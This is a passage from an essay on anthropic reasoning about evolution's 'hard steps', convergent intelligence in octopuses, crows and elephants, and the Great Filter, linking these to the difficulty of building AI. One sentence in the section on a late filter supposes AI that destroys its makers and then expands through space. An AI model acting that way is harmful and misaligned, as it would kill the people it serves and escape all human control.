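- **Animal multicellularity.** At least four other groups, including land plants, evolved complex bodies. Animals differ in having cells that can swallow other cells, and the first of them may have filled the niche for such bodies.
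- ***Homo sapiens*.** Other species use tools, solve problems and follow another animal's gaze, so the human difference may be one of degree. Our ancestors may also have displaced relatives with similar abilities.

These explanations weaken the inference from a single origin to an improbable one. They do much less to show that the steps were probable, because a rival that left no trace is hard to distinguish from one that never existed. The two light-harvesting systems are better evidence that a step was probable, since both survive. Neanderthals are a poor example of a second origin, because they inherited most of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with us.

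### The premise that Carter needed

Carter's argument had to assume that the pace of evolution is not directly related to the Sun's lifetime and that nothing had greatly delayed our arrival. Mills and colleagues reject both assumptions. They argue that life evolves with the planet's surface, which changes as the Sun brightens, the interior cools and organisms alter the air. In their view, humans exist near the end of Earth's habitable period because that is when conditions on the surface allow them to exist.

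Work by Doughty and colleagues, described in Popular Science's *Earth's closest alien life probably isn't very advanced, says new study*, links the pace of evolution more directly to the star. They measure a planet's evolutionary progress by its total photosynthesis to date. TRAPPIST-1e is billions of years older than Earth, but it orbits a dim star, and they estimate that life there would have fixed only 21% as much carbon, so it might still be microbial. Dim stars also last longest, so the time evolution takes would be related to the star's lifetime. This conclusion assumes that the amount of photosynthesis sets the pace of evolution, which is an extrapolation from Earth.

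Unless something ties the pace of oxygenation to the length of the habitable period, Mills and colleagues have moved Carter's coincidence from biology to geology. Oxygen took about 4.2 billion years to settle near its present level, in a habitable period they put at 5.6 billion, but it might have taken a tenth as long or ten times as long. Suppose the delay could be anything from 10 million years upwards, with each tenfold range equally likely. It would then last at least 4.2 billion years on about 5% of the planets where it ended within 5.6 billion. A single hard step would finish that late on 25% of the planets where it finished within the same period. On these assumptions, the hard step explains our late arrival better.

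These assumptions may favor Carter's argument too much, though. Some proposed causes of the rise in oxygen, such as changes in volcanoes and the crust, depend on the cooling of Earth's mantle, which takes billions of years on any similar planet. If one of these explanations is right, a delay of that length would not be surprising, and we would have less reason to consider a range of many powers of ten.

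Oxygen might also have risen by luck. Mills and colleagues think that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise needed only time. Some models put that time at 100,000 years and others at hundreds of millions. They allow that planets with the right mass, composition or orbit might be rare, and that on some planets oxygen might build up too late or never. They accept that if the rise in oxygen was unlikely, a geological version of the hard-steps model would still hold.

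The timing is also compatible with a hard step at the end. Humans appeared about 400 million years after the air became breathable for them, with about a billion years left. If they had the same chance of appearing in every year of that window, the best-fitting average wait is about half a billion years. That average fits the date only 1.3 times as well as an average wait of 10^1000 years. The history of oxygen is therefore hardly any evidence that human intelligence was probable, although it removes a reason for thinking it was improbable.

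### Replies and possible tests

Mills and colleagues claim to offer a justifiable and testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Some of the publicity went further. In Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*, Macalady says that our existence is "probably not an evolutionary fluke".

In his reply, Hanson keeps the model and subtracts such delays from the window. He and three colleagues had already included delays in the model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their version also covers a planet where life dies out unless it achieves some development within a limited time. They treat this roughly as a delay followed by a single chance, which does not increase the number of hard steps inferred from the dates. A defender of hard steps can therefore accept most of the environmental history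 that Mills and colleagues describe.

Other researchers still use Carter's model. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) cites the reassessment but also works out what a longer future for the biosphere would imply under the model. It estimates that the biosphere could last at most another 1.86 billion years. Humans would then have appeared after 71% of Earth's habitable period instead of 82%, so the timing would be less of a coincidence on either view.

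Better evidence could come from the atmospheres of other planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare even on planets much like Earth. If life is easy but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard, many planets should have life but few should have oxygen-rich air. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find all the stages of Earth's atmosphere, with later stages on older planets. The selection effect would not distort this evidence, just as it would not distort evidence of a second origin of life. But a survey of atmospheres could not show whether animals on those planets became intelligent. Mills and colleagues would therefore look for signs of technology, which their model predicts on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

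One proposed test on Earth is for biologists to work out what each candidate step required and compare this with reconstructions of past conditions. If several steps turned out to have been possible for a billion years before they happened, the environmental explanation would be much weaker.

### The genetic code and symbolic language

Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues, in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, keep the idea of improbable transitions but propose the genetic code and symbolic language, much as Carter did in 1983. Neither appears as such among the five popular candidates.

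Both involve a code that is useless without something to read it. A gene is a string of chemical letters, and a cell reads them in groups of three to assemble a protein. The machinery that does the reading consists partly of proteins, which genes also specify, so the code and its reader depend on each other. Prokopenko and colleagues call such a transition an algorithmic bottleneck. It requires a set of symbols, a mechanism that interprets them, and a loop in which the symbols help to build or maintain the mechanism.

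They write the interpreter as I = f(C), because the code C specifies it, and the code as C = g(I), because organisms built with the interpreter preserve and copy the code. A lineage gets through the bottleneck when it reaches a pair that satisfies both equations, so that

C = g(f(C)).

A half-formed code with a half-formed reader may not maintain itself long enough to improve.

A word is useful only if others understand it, and a group that cannot cooperate gains little from words. Prokopenko and colleagues compare this to the Stag Hunt game. Suppose two people who hunt a stag together get 4 each, someone who hunts hares alone always gets 3, and someone who hunts a stag without help gets nothing. If a fraction x of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter gets 4x on average, which is more than 3 only if x is above 3/4. Cooperation therefore spreads if x starts above 3/4 and collapses if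 it starts below, even though everyone would be better off if they all cooperated.

When communication and cooperation each depend on the other to succeed, Prokopenko and colleagues expect the combined system to behave like a ball rolling along a ridge towards a mountain pass, where the slightest sideways push sends it down the slope. Errors and cheating could similarly drive a population away from a shared code just as it comes close to one. The population may then settle into a stable way of life without one. Honeybees, for example, tell each other where food is by dancing, but they cannot embed one message in another or build on a record of earlier dances.

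A lineage might have to pass a bottleneck of this kind early or not at all. For instance, chemical networks that came to depend on RNA might have lost the chance to evolve proteins. Shulman and Bostrom's example of nervous systems that become dead ends is similar. The time left on Earth does not limit how improbable it could be to pass such a bottleneck.

Prokopenko and colleagues call all this a conjecture. They argue that the games may have such unstable points, but they do not simulate how the genetic code or language arose, or estimate how often a population would get past such a point. An unstable point need not make success rare, since many populations may approach it over millions of years. Prokopenko and colleagues also acknowledge the danger of mistaking features of our own history for general laws.

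Their account of the genetic code also explains its uniqueness without relying on luck. Early cells probably exchanged genes freely, and those that shared a code could use each other's innovations. This would have led them towards a single code even if many codes had been easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for their five candidates.

### Language as a starting point for engineers

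If Mills and colleagues are right, humans evolved late because the atmosphere took a long time to accumulate enough oxygen, a delay that AI engineers do not face. The four billion years before humans would then greatly overstate how long evolution took to produce intelligence once conditions allowed it. But a geologically short period can still include millions of years of selection, so we cannot infer from their model how much work remains for engineers.

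Prokopenko and colleagues treat language as a rare achievement that came late on Earth. If they are right, engineers who tried to evolve intelligence from simulated animals might see their populations come close to language many times without reaching it, and the computing power spent on one simulated Earth might not be enough. Prokopenko and colleagues mention simulations in which limits on memory and attention led artificial agents to form compact internal representations, but that is much less than a population inventing a shared language.

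Engineers who train a system on human text already have C, in the notation above, and need only an interpreter for it. They do not have to get a population to agree on what words mean, or keep it cooperating while the words are still of little use. Prokopenko and colleagues say their conjecture does not make other apes intrinsically incapable of language, because a species' capacity for language is distinct from its chance of evolving one. If inventing language was the improbable step, a system that learns from text starts after that step, no matter how few planets ever reach it.

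This depends on which part was improbable. Language may have spread only because some rare change in the brain had already made people able to learn and use it. Engineers could then get the products of that change from text, but they would still have to find a substitute for the change itself.

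## Animal intelligence that evolved more than once

As far as we know, language arose in only one lineage, but many of the abilities that preceded it arose several times. Octopuses, crows and elephants all learn, remember and use tools, and the last ancestor each shared with us was probably a much simpler animal. Such cases of convergent evolution are partly free of the selection effect. Our existence guarantees that every trait human-level intelligence requires evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of these traits evolved again in a lineage that produced no observers.

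Repeated evolution also tells us something that dates cannot. In Carter's model, the date of a hard step is the same however hard the step was. The number of other lineages with a trait does depend on how hard the trait is to evolve. Suppose that, from a given starting point, a trait evolves in an average of μ lineages per planet. If each lineage has a small, independent chance, observers who need the trait should find it in μ other lineages on average, besides their own. The chance that they find it in exactly three others is

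e^(−μ) × μ³ / 6.

| Average number of lineages per planet (μ) | Chance of finding three others | Chance that a planet evolves the trait at all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 95% |
| 1 | 6% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 6,600 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 6 million | 1% |

If a trait were as rare as Hard Intelligence implies, the chance of finding three other cases would be less than one in 10^3000. Three independent cases would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the trait was not that hard to evolve from the starting point. But it is hard to judge how independent the cases are and how the animals' abilities relate to ours.

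### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature, also ancestral to earthworms and nematodes, with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They have good memories, communicate by visual signals and use tools.

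An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can carry out many movements without detailed instructions from the brain. Its genome contains a greatly enlarged family of genes for protocadherins, proteins that help neurons connect to the right partners. The same family expanded separately in vertebrates. Octopuses have also gained dozens of new microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, and these are active mainly in nervous tissue. So the octopus and vertebrate lineages started with some of the same genes, but much of the complexity of their nervous systems evolved after they separated.

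Corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists have since seen wild crows of her species bend their tools, so the hook may have been less of an invention than it seemed. Wild crows also make tools from sticks and leaves to catch insects, and pass on their ways of using these tools. Corvids deceive one another to protect their food stores.

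The common ancestor of elephants and humans lived much more recently, about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number, appear to show empathy and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that describes them as comparable to the non-human great apes.

Each case is evidence only about what happened after the animal's lineage separated from ours. Elephants provide evidence about the last 100 million years, and the traits our common ancestor with them already had could have taken any amount of luck to evolve. Octopuses cover a period more than five times as long, but their nervous systems are the least like ours, so it is harder to tell whether evolution solved the same problem in both lineages.

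### How birds and mammals build their forebrains

The evidence from crows depends partly on how much of a bird's brain evolved separately from ours. Mammals do much of their most complex processing in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet. Birds lack this sheet, and their pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals, consists mostly of clusters of neurons.

Birds and mammals process sights and sounds through similar circuits. One set of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Biologists have argued for decades about whether both groups inherited this circuit from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. In 2025, the journal *Science* published three studies that bear on the question.

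Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, reasoned that if birds and mammals inherited a circuit from a common ancestor, their embryos should build it from the same region and in the same order. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later checked where the marked neurons had settled. In the main bird circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first. In the mouse cortex, other neurons form before the ones that receive signals from the thalamus, and the neurons that combine signals form last.

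The main bird circuit also grows from a different part of the embryo's brain, which in mammals produces mostly the amygdala and an area that processes smells. A second bird circuit does grow from the same region as the neocortex. Its neurons formed mainly in the middle and late stages, and neurons from both stages settled in all three parts of the circuit. In mice, by contrast, when a neuron forms largely determines its role.

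One gecko circuit develops in much the same order as the main bird circuit, but another resembles the mammalian one. That resemblance could mean that the common ancestor already had a circuit that developed in the mammalian order and that birds later changed it. The gecko results come from only eight embryos, too few for a statistical test.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early. They pooled equal numbers from each species and grouped them by similarity. The excitatory neurons, which include the three types that make up the circuit, fell into six groups, four of which consisted almost entirely of cells from one species. The inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, fell into four groups, all more evenly mixed than those four. The researchers conclude that the sensory circuits evolved separately, although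 birds and mammals inherited many of the same inhibitory cells.

This conclusion assumes that inherited circuits keep the same pattern of development. In support of this, the researchers had used the same marking technique on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and found that it developed in much the same order across species, so the technique can detect an inherited plan. They also simulated growing networks and found that the chick and mouse orders of development could produce similar activity. They infer that similar demands shaped both circuits, but the simulation uses largely random connections, so this is weaker evidence than the embryos.

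*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi et al., 2025) catalogued the cells of the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. It also found that most types of inhibitory neuron are shared. Excitatory neurons have changed little in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, but have diverged elsewhere. One exception is the mesopallium, a region of the bird brain whose neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

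They also found that two regions of the bird pallium with different embryonic origins become more alike in their gene activity late in development. A neuron's region of origin therefore doesn't always determine what it becomes, so it is a less decisive test of inheritance. In a 2024 preprint, Zaremba and colleagues called the similarity between the mesopallium and the deep cortex a homology, meaning that birds and mammals both inherited it from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues would count cells with similar gene activity as convergent if they developed differently. Both teams found the similarity in the mesopallium, and they share two researchers, so they disagree more about what counts as inheritance than about the data.

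In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. They report that inhibitory neurons are very similar in birds and mammals, while excitatory neurons are similar to varying degrees. Here too, neurons in the mesopallium are closest to those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

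Some biologists trace more of the circuitry to a common ancestor. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* proposes that the ancestor of birds, turtles and mammals already had several of the neuron types found in the layers of the neocortex. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* dates the basic connections of the neocortex even earlier, to the first vertebrates. However, *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* cites a comparison of more than 5,000 genes that mostly does not support homology between the adult regions. *Non-thalamic origin of zebrafish sensory nuclei implies convergent evolution of visual pathways* argues that fish and land vertebrates also evolved similar visual pathways separately.

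I think the 2025 studies make it likely that birds and mammals evolved these circuits independently, using a partly inherited set of cells. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) quotes Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, comparing the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits because those wings also evolved independently, starting from the same inherited forelimb.

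But this research examined chicks, geckos and mice, not crows, and the circuits it compared process sensory information. The studies don't show how crows plan or solve problems, or that reasoning evolved twice. If the rival view is right and the circuit was inherited, crows could still have become intelligent separately, but they would have started from a more advanced ancestor, and the evolution of that circuit could have been the unlikely step.

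### Luck in the common ancestor

All these lineages inherited nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once on Earth. Some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, but this is disputed. If neurons did evolve only once, they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the ancestor we share with octopuses might have been essential for large brains and extremely unlikely to evolve. Eyes depend on similarly obscure inherited features. They evolved many times and look very different in humans, octopuses and flies, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins and on regulatory genes such as PAX6, which were already present in a common ancestor.

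The calculation with μ applies only to evolution after the common ancestor, so the convergence gives no information about how rare that ancestor is. Clever animals might evolve easily from such an ancestor even if it appears on only one planet in 10^1000. Later shared ancestors could also have depended on unlikely steps that the convergence doesn't reveal. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* suggests that the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had all the main divisions of the pallium.

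Conditions on Earth, such as its geology and a lack of meteor impacts, could also have been unusually favourable to every lineage. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would mean any serious problem for AI designers. They find it somewhat more plausible that neurons contain a difficult piece of design that we have overlooked, because even computer models that predict a neuron's behaviour well could be missing something important.

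### Designs that might not reach human level

An octopus or a crow might rely on a design that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people but use methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. If so, we could learn little about AI from how easily such an animal evolved. This concern is greatest for octopuses, whose neurons are mostly outside the brain. It is smaller for elephants, which share the mammalian cortex with us, but they are also the weakest evidence of independent evolution.

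The similarities between bird and mammal circuits reduce this concern for crows, because they suggest that evolution can produce comparable information processing with a different brain layout. Some concern remains because nobody knows how much intelligence selection could produce with the bird layout.

### The lack of a second human-level species

The absence of other human-level species on Earth is only weak evidence that it is hard to get from a crow or an elephant to a human, partly because *Homo sapiens* appeared only about 300,000 years ago. If other lineages produced a human-level species once every 10 million years on average, there would be a 97% chance that none had appeared since then. Even at one every million years, the chance would be 74%. If such a species had appeared long before us and developed technology, its members might be asking, instead of us, why no other species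 had reached their level.

The first species to reach human-level intelligence may also stop others from evolving it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions, including, they say, those of all other hominids, and have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user. If species with human-level intelligence typically do this, most of them will find no equals on their planet, however easily such intelligence evolves. The problem resembles estimating the frequency of disasters that would have wiped out humanity. Our past cannot include one, so a simple count would underestimate how often they happen.

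A species could pre-empt us only if it could transform its surroundings, and a dolphin with human-level intelligence might never develop technology. Such an animal could have lived in the oceans for millions of years without preventing our evolution, so the lack of any known example is slight evidence against the idea that human-level intelligence evolves very easily. The evidence is only slight because most of the other clever animals can handle tools, as Shulman and Bostrom note, so there may have been few lineages that could have become intelligent without pre-empting us.

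### Did an asteroid make room for intelligence?

Another objection is that crows, elephants and humans may all have benefited from the same lucky event after their lineages separated. Some older measurements suggest that brain size relative to body size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and began to rise only after an asteroid killed most of them 66 million years ago. Perhaps the dinosaurs had kept more intelligent animals from evolving. The impact would then have needed to be severe enough to remove them but mild enough to spare the ancestors of birds and mammals. If so, crows, elephants and humans are not independent cases of intelligence evolving.

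The fossil evidence only partly fits this. Some close relatives of mammals already had larger brains for their size in the early Jurassic, more than 100 million years before the impact. Some small feathered dinosaurs also had large brains by reptile standards. After the impact, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell for several million years before rising. The extinction may well have allowed large-brained mammals to evolve, but the fossils do not show a long standstill followed by an immediate rise.

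Relative brain size is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. Zaremba and colleagues note that researchers attribute birds' abilities partly to more densely packed brain cells, which can't be inferred from the volume of a fossil skull. Octopuses are even harder to assess. The impact also killed many sea animals, so it could have helped octopuses too, but their soft brains leave hardly any trace from which to check this.

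If the objection is right, crows and elephants are weaker evidence about how often intelligence evolves on other planets. The objection matters less for AI. Dinosaurs that kept mammals small would have been an obstacle for natural selection, but an AI designer can choose to select for intelligence. The objection would not show that the algorithms for intelligence were hard to find once selection favoured them.

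### What looks easy and what remains open

The convergence makes it look fairly easy for evolution to get from animals with simple nervous systems, which lived more than half a billion years ago, to animals about as clever as octopuses, crows and elephants. Shulman concludes that reaching this level did not take a hard step much after the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups first appear in the fossil record. Complex learning and tool use also appeared in other lineages, so they probably did not depend on one improbable event late in our own.

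Shulman sees three ways to explain this. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor. There may be a hard step between clever animals and humans. Or, because of the selection effect, our ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. We cannot tell which is right from the animals alone, because under all three we should expect to find octopuses and crows much like those we have.

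Shulman and Bostrom consider the evidence significant for AI if most of the innovations that matter came after nervous systems first evolved. I agree for perception, learning and simple tool use. But octopuses, crows and elephants are not known to have evolved symbolic language, which Prokopenko and colleagues consider a candidate for an improbable transition. We therefore can't infer from convergence how hard it was to get from clever animals to humans, or to evolve life, complex cells and the first neurons.

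## What the absence of visible aliens adds

Astronomical observations might show how often other planets go on to produce civilisations, which studies of animals on Earth can't do. A civilisation that spread between the stars and rebuilt what it found there could be visible from a great distance, and astronomers have seen no sign of one.

### The Great Filter

The Great Filter is whatever keeps most lifeless matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps on the way: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and colonisation on a scale that others could see. He expected the last step to follow naturally, since life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and a few colonists are enough even if everyone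 else stays at home. He put the chance that our descendants will start such an expansion within a million years at more than one in a thousand. Yet none of the roughly 10^21 stars in the observable universe seems to have produced a civilisation that did so.

If each star system passes the steps with probabilities p₁ to p₉, the expected number of expansions is

10^21 × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₉.

An empty sky suggests that this number is not much above one, so the product should be around 10^−21 or less. The empty sky does not show which steps are improbable. If the steps up to our stage have a combined probability of 10^−20, one civilisation in ten could go on to expand. If they have a combined probability of 10^−6, only about one in 10^15 could. The easier it was to get this far, the worse our prospects are, so Hanson thought that signs of life elsewhere would be bad news. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks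 in evolution*, Prokopenko and colleagues place the filter at the genetic code and symbolic language, both of which humans have already passed.

Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled that they have found none, because they have searched so little of the sky. That is a good reply to anyone who infers from radio silence that there are no civilisations like ours. But Hanson's argument concerns civilisations that take stars apart or surround them with solar collectors, which would be much harder to miss.

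### How surprising an empty galaxy is

Many people find the absence of visible aliens paradoxical because plausible guesses for the factors in the Drake equation often multiply to a large number of civilisations. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attribute the paradox to using a single best guess for each factor.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the effect of uncertainty with nine factors that are multiplied together to give the chance of a civilisation per star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each is set to its best guess of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the probability of none is about 4 × 10^−44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. A few low factors together are enough to empty a galaxy,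 while a minority of very crowded galaxies keeps the average at 100 civilisations.

For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues assign a range to every factor in the Drake equation. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest, with a median rate of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The mean result is 27 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, but the median is 0.32. The table shows the probability that we are alone, before and after several kinds of evidence from the sky.

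| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has ever reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The absence of alien settlers is strong evidence about how rare human-level intelligence is, provided that travel between stars is feasible and we would recognise signs of settlement. Failed searches for alien signals are very weak evidence.

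The starting figures depend on a judgement about the origin of life. Recombining published guesses for each factor instead lowered the chance that we are alone to 30% for the Galaxy and 10% for the observable universe. The lower limit that Baak and Snoek derive from our own existence still leaves a 32% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

Sandberg and colleagues also work out which factors we should revise because we see no aliens. This evidence lowers the most uncertain factors most. The median chance that life begins on a suitable planet falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of civilisations at most halves. They conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, unless the uncertainty about past steps spans less than seven orders of magnitude.

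*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes the related point that the empty sky cannot strongly favour a late filter if an early one was already plausible. Sandberg and colleagues also find a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe even when every factor except the origin of life is set to its most optimistic published value. Even a late filter that made an empty sky certain would therefore raise its probability only about threefold.

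### Grace's argument for a late filter

That reasoning leaves out SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us. In 2010, the researcher Katja Grace argued that SIA favours a filter ahead of us. Suppose a billion planets have simple life. If the filter is early, one of them reaches our stage and then expands. If the filter is late, all of them reach our stage and one expands. Both hypotheses predict one expansion, so the absence of visible aliens doesn't favour either, but a late filter implies a billion times as many civilisations in our position. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, SIA therefore makes a late filter a billion times as likely as an early one.

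The hypotheses need not be equally plausible at the start. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a prior credence of only 0.1%, which SIA amplifies. With the numbers above, someone who gave a late filter that prior would end up favouring it by about a million to one. SIA alone implies that civilisations like ours are common. Combined with the absence of visible aliens, it implies that something must stop nearly all of them from expanding.

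All three principles examined in Grace's *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter* can raise the estimated risk of human extinction, though SSA does so only for some choices of parameters, according to the abstract reproduced in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015). According to *sia and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, combining SSA with the Great Filter gives a result close to the Doomsday argument, which infers humanity's prospects from our place among all humans.

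*sia wont doom you* objects that Grace's argument ignores time, although we know roughly how old the Galaxy and the universe are. If all civilisations had reached our stage recently, they could be common and still invisible without a late filter. But planets differ in age by billions of years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if nearly all of their civilisations had arisen within the last few thousand years. Grace's argument therefore needs a model of when civilisations appear.

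### Olson and Ord's predictions

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, provide such a model. Civilisations reach our stage at an unknown rate γ, and a fraction q of them start to expand between galaxies at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. Nobody like us can arise in space that they have already occupied. The number of civilisations that appear today and find their surroundings empty is proportional to

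γ × e^(−γqv³s),

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the share of space still free. Olson and Ord consider every power of ten for γ equally likely over a wide range, and adding up the results over that range gives a total proportional to

1 / (q × v³).

SIA multiplies the prior probability of each pair of values by this total. If few civilisations expand, or if they expand slowly, many more can reach our stage before the universe fills up. Someone who thought q was equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/1,000 should now favour 1/1,000 by 500 to 1. Someone who thought the speed was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should now be 99.9% sure that it is 0.1.

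A low q need not mean that civilisations go extinct, since they might choose not to expand. But if a civilisation must pass several independent obstacles to expand, then under SIA the same rule makes each obstacle look harder to pass. These obstacles include any extinction risk that all civilisations face.

A survey of the sky would change the estimate of expansion speed, v. When civilisations expand slowly, their light arrives long before their colonists do, so a universe with many slow civilisations should have many visible ones. If a perfect survey found none, the estimate of v would return exactly to its value before SIA was applied. Olson and Ord leave open how close existing observations come to such a survey. The estimate of q would stay low whatever the survey found. It would rise again only if humanity began to expand, which would be too late for the estimate to serve as a warning.

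They treat the prediction about speed as a test of SIA. Breakthrough Starshot is a project to send spacecraft to the stars at a fifth of the speed of light. If SIA and the model are right, its engineers should meet unexpected difficulties. If much higher speeds start to look practical, either SIA or the model is probably wrong, and the pessimism about humanity's survival loses its support.

### Grabby aliens

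*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* uses a similar picture of expansion to explain why we exist so early in the universe's history. Hanson and his co-authors call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. No civilisation like ours can later arise in that space.

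We seem to have arisen early, because small stars can last for trillions of years. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n steps within time t grows as t^n, so long-lived planets are far more likely to produce civilisations, and most civilisations should arise in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the earliest 1% of civilisations in nearly every version of the model tested. Grabby civilisations would set a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any civilisation that finds the universe empty must have arisen early.

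The model has three parameters:

- **The power n** determines how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time. The authors base it on the number of hard steps in Earth's history and use 6 as their middle value for a large volume of space.
- **The timescale** determines how common grabby civilisations are. The authors estimate it by treating our date as a random pick from the dates on which such civilisations begin, whether or not we ever become one.
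- **The speed of expansion** comes from the empty sky. By the time a typical grabby civilisation begins, others already control between a third and a half of the universe. If they moved slowly, we should see regions larger than the full Moon that they had altered. If they move at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, and most places from which we could see them are places they would already have taken. The authors infer a speed of more than half the speed of light.

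With these values, grabby civilisations arise about once in a million galaxies, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. For n = 6, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each grabby one before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our Galaxy. To expect one there now, the ratio must exceed 10 million, if each lasts a million years. Anyone who expects to find neighbours in the Galaxy should therefore put humanity's own chance of becoming grabby below one in 10,000.

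Olson and Ord predict a low speed rather than this high one, but they do so before counting any evidence from the sky. In both models, slow expansion becomes less likely if we are sure that we would have seen it. In Olson and Ord's model, this only cancels the shift toward low speeds that SIA had introduced.

### Objections to the grabby model

If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the t^n law loses its basis in Earth's history. Fewer hard steps would also make it less puzzling that we appeared so early. If there were two, the most that Carter allowed in 1983, and planets stayed habitable for at most 20 billion years, about one civilisation in ten would appear as early as ours. In that case, the puzzle depends on whether dim, long-lived stars can produce observers. Hanson and his co-authors argue that the usual reasons for excluding those stars assume that life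 must follow a path like Earth's, and that many of the problems with such stars would hardly matter on a planet covered by ocean.

Whether our early date needs explaining also depends on how we reason from our existence. Under SIA, only the number of observers in our situation today matters, and that number is the same whether trillions of other civilisations arise later or none do, so the puzzle disappears. Under SSA, the puzzle remains if we treat ourselves as a random pick from all civilisations that arise in empty space. If we instead treat ourselves as a random pick from all individuals, the model creates a new puzzle, because nearly everyone would belong to a grabby civilisation and we do not.

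*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible, since machines might spread through space with only a faint signature. If so, the empty sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and it would make sense to search for artefacts, perhaps on the Moon. This objection also weakens Hanson's original argument for the filter. The grabby model allows for subtle changes in appearance, but it then can't estimate how fast civilizations expand, and astronomers would have to look for faint circular borders in the sky.

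### A late filter and AI

Grace inferred that a late filter is evidence against AI that can spread between the stars. If many civilisations reach our stage and usually go on to develop such AI, some of it should have reached us or become visible. Supposing that the AI destroyed its makers would not explain why we see no aliens, because the AI could still expand without them. The inference does not apply to human-level AI that stays on its own planet.

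Shulman and Bostrom reply by appealing to the simulation hypothesis. SIA supports a late filter, but it also makes it almost certain that we are simulated, which supports the feasibility of AI, at least in the world where the simulation runs. The empty sky would then be part of the simulation, so it would be poor evidence about what stops civilisations outside it. Someone who rejects SIA does not need this reply, because most of the case for a late filter depends on SIA.

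An early filter would weaken the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve, but it would not necessarily make AI hard to build. In Sandberg and colleagues' calculation, the absence of visible aliens is mainly evidence against life starting easily, and engineers do not have to repeat the origin of life to build AI.

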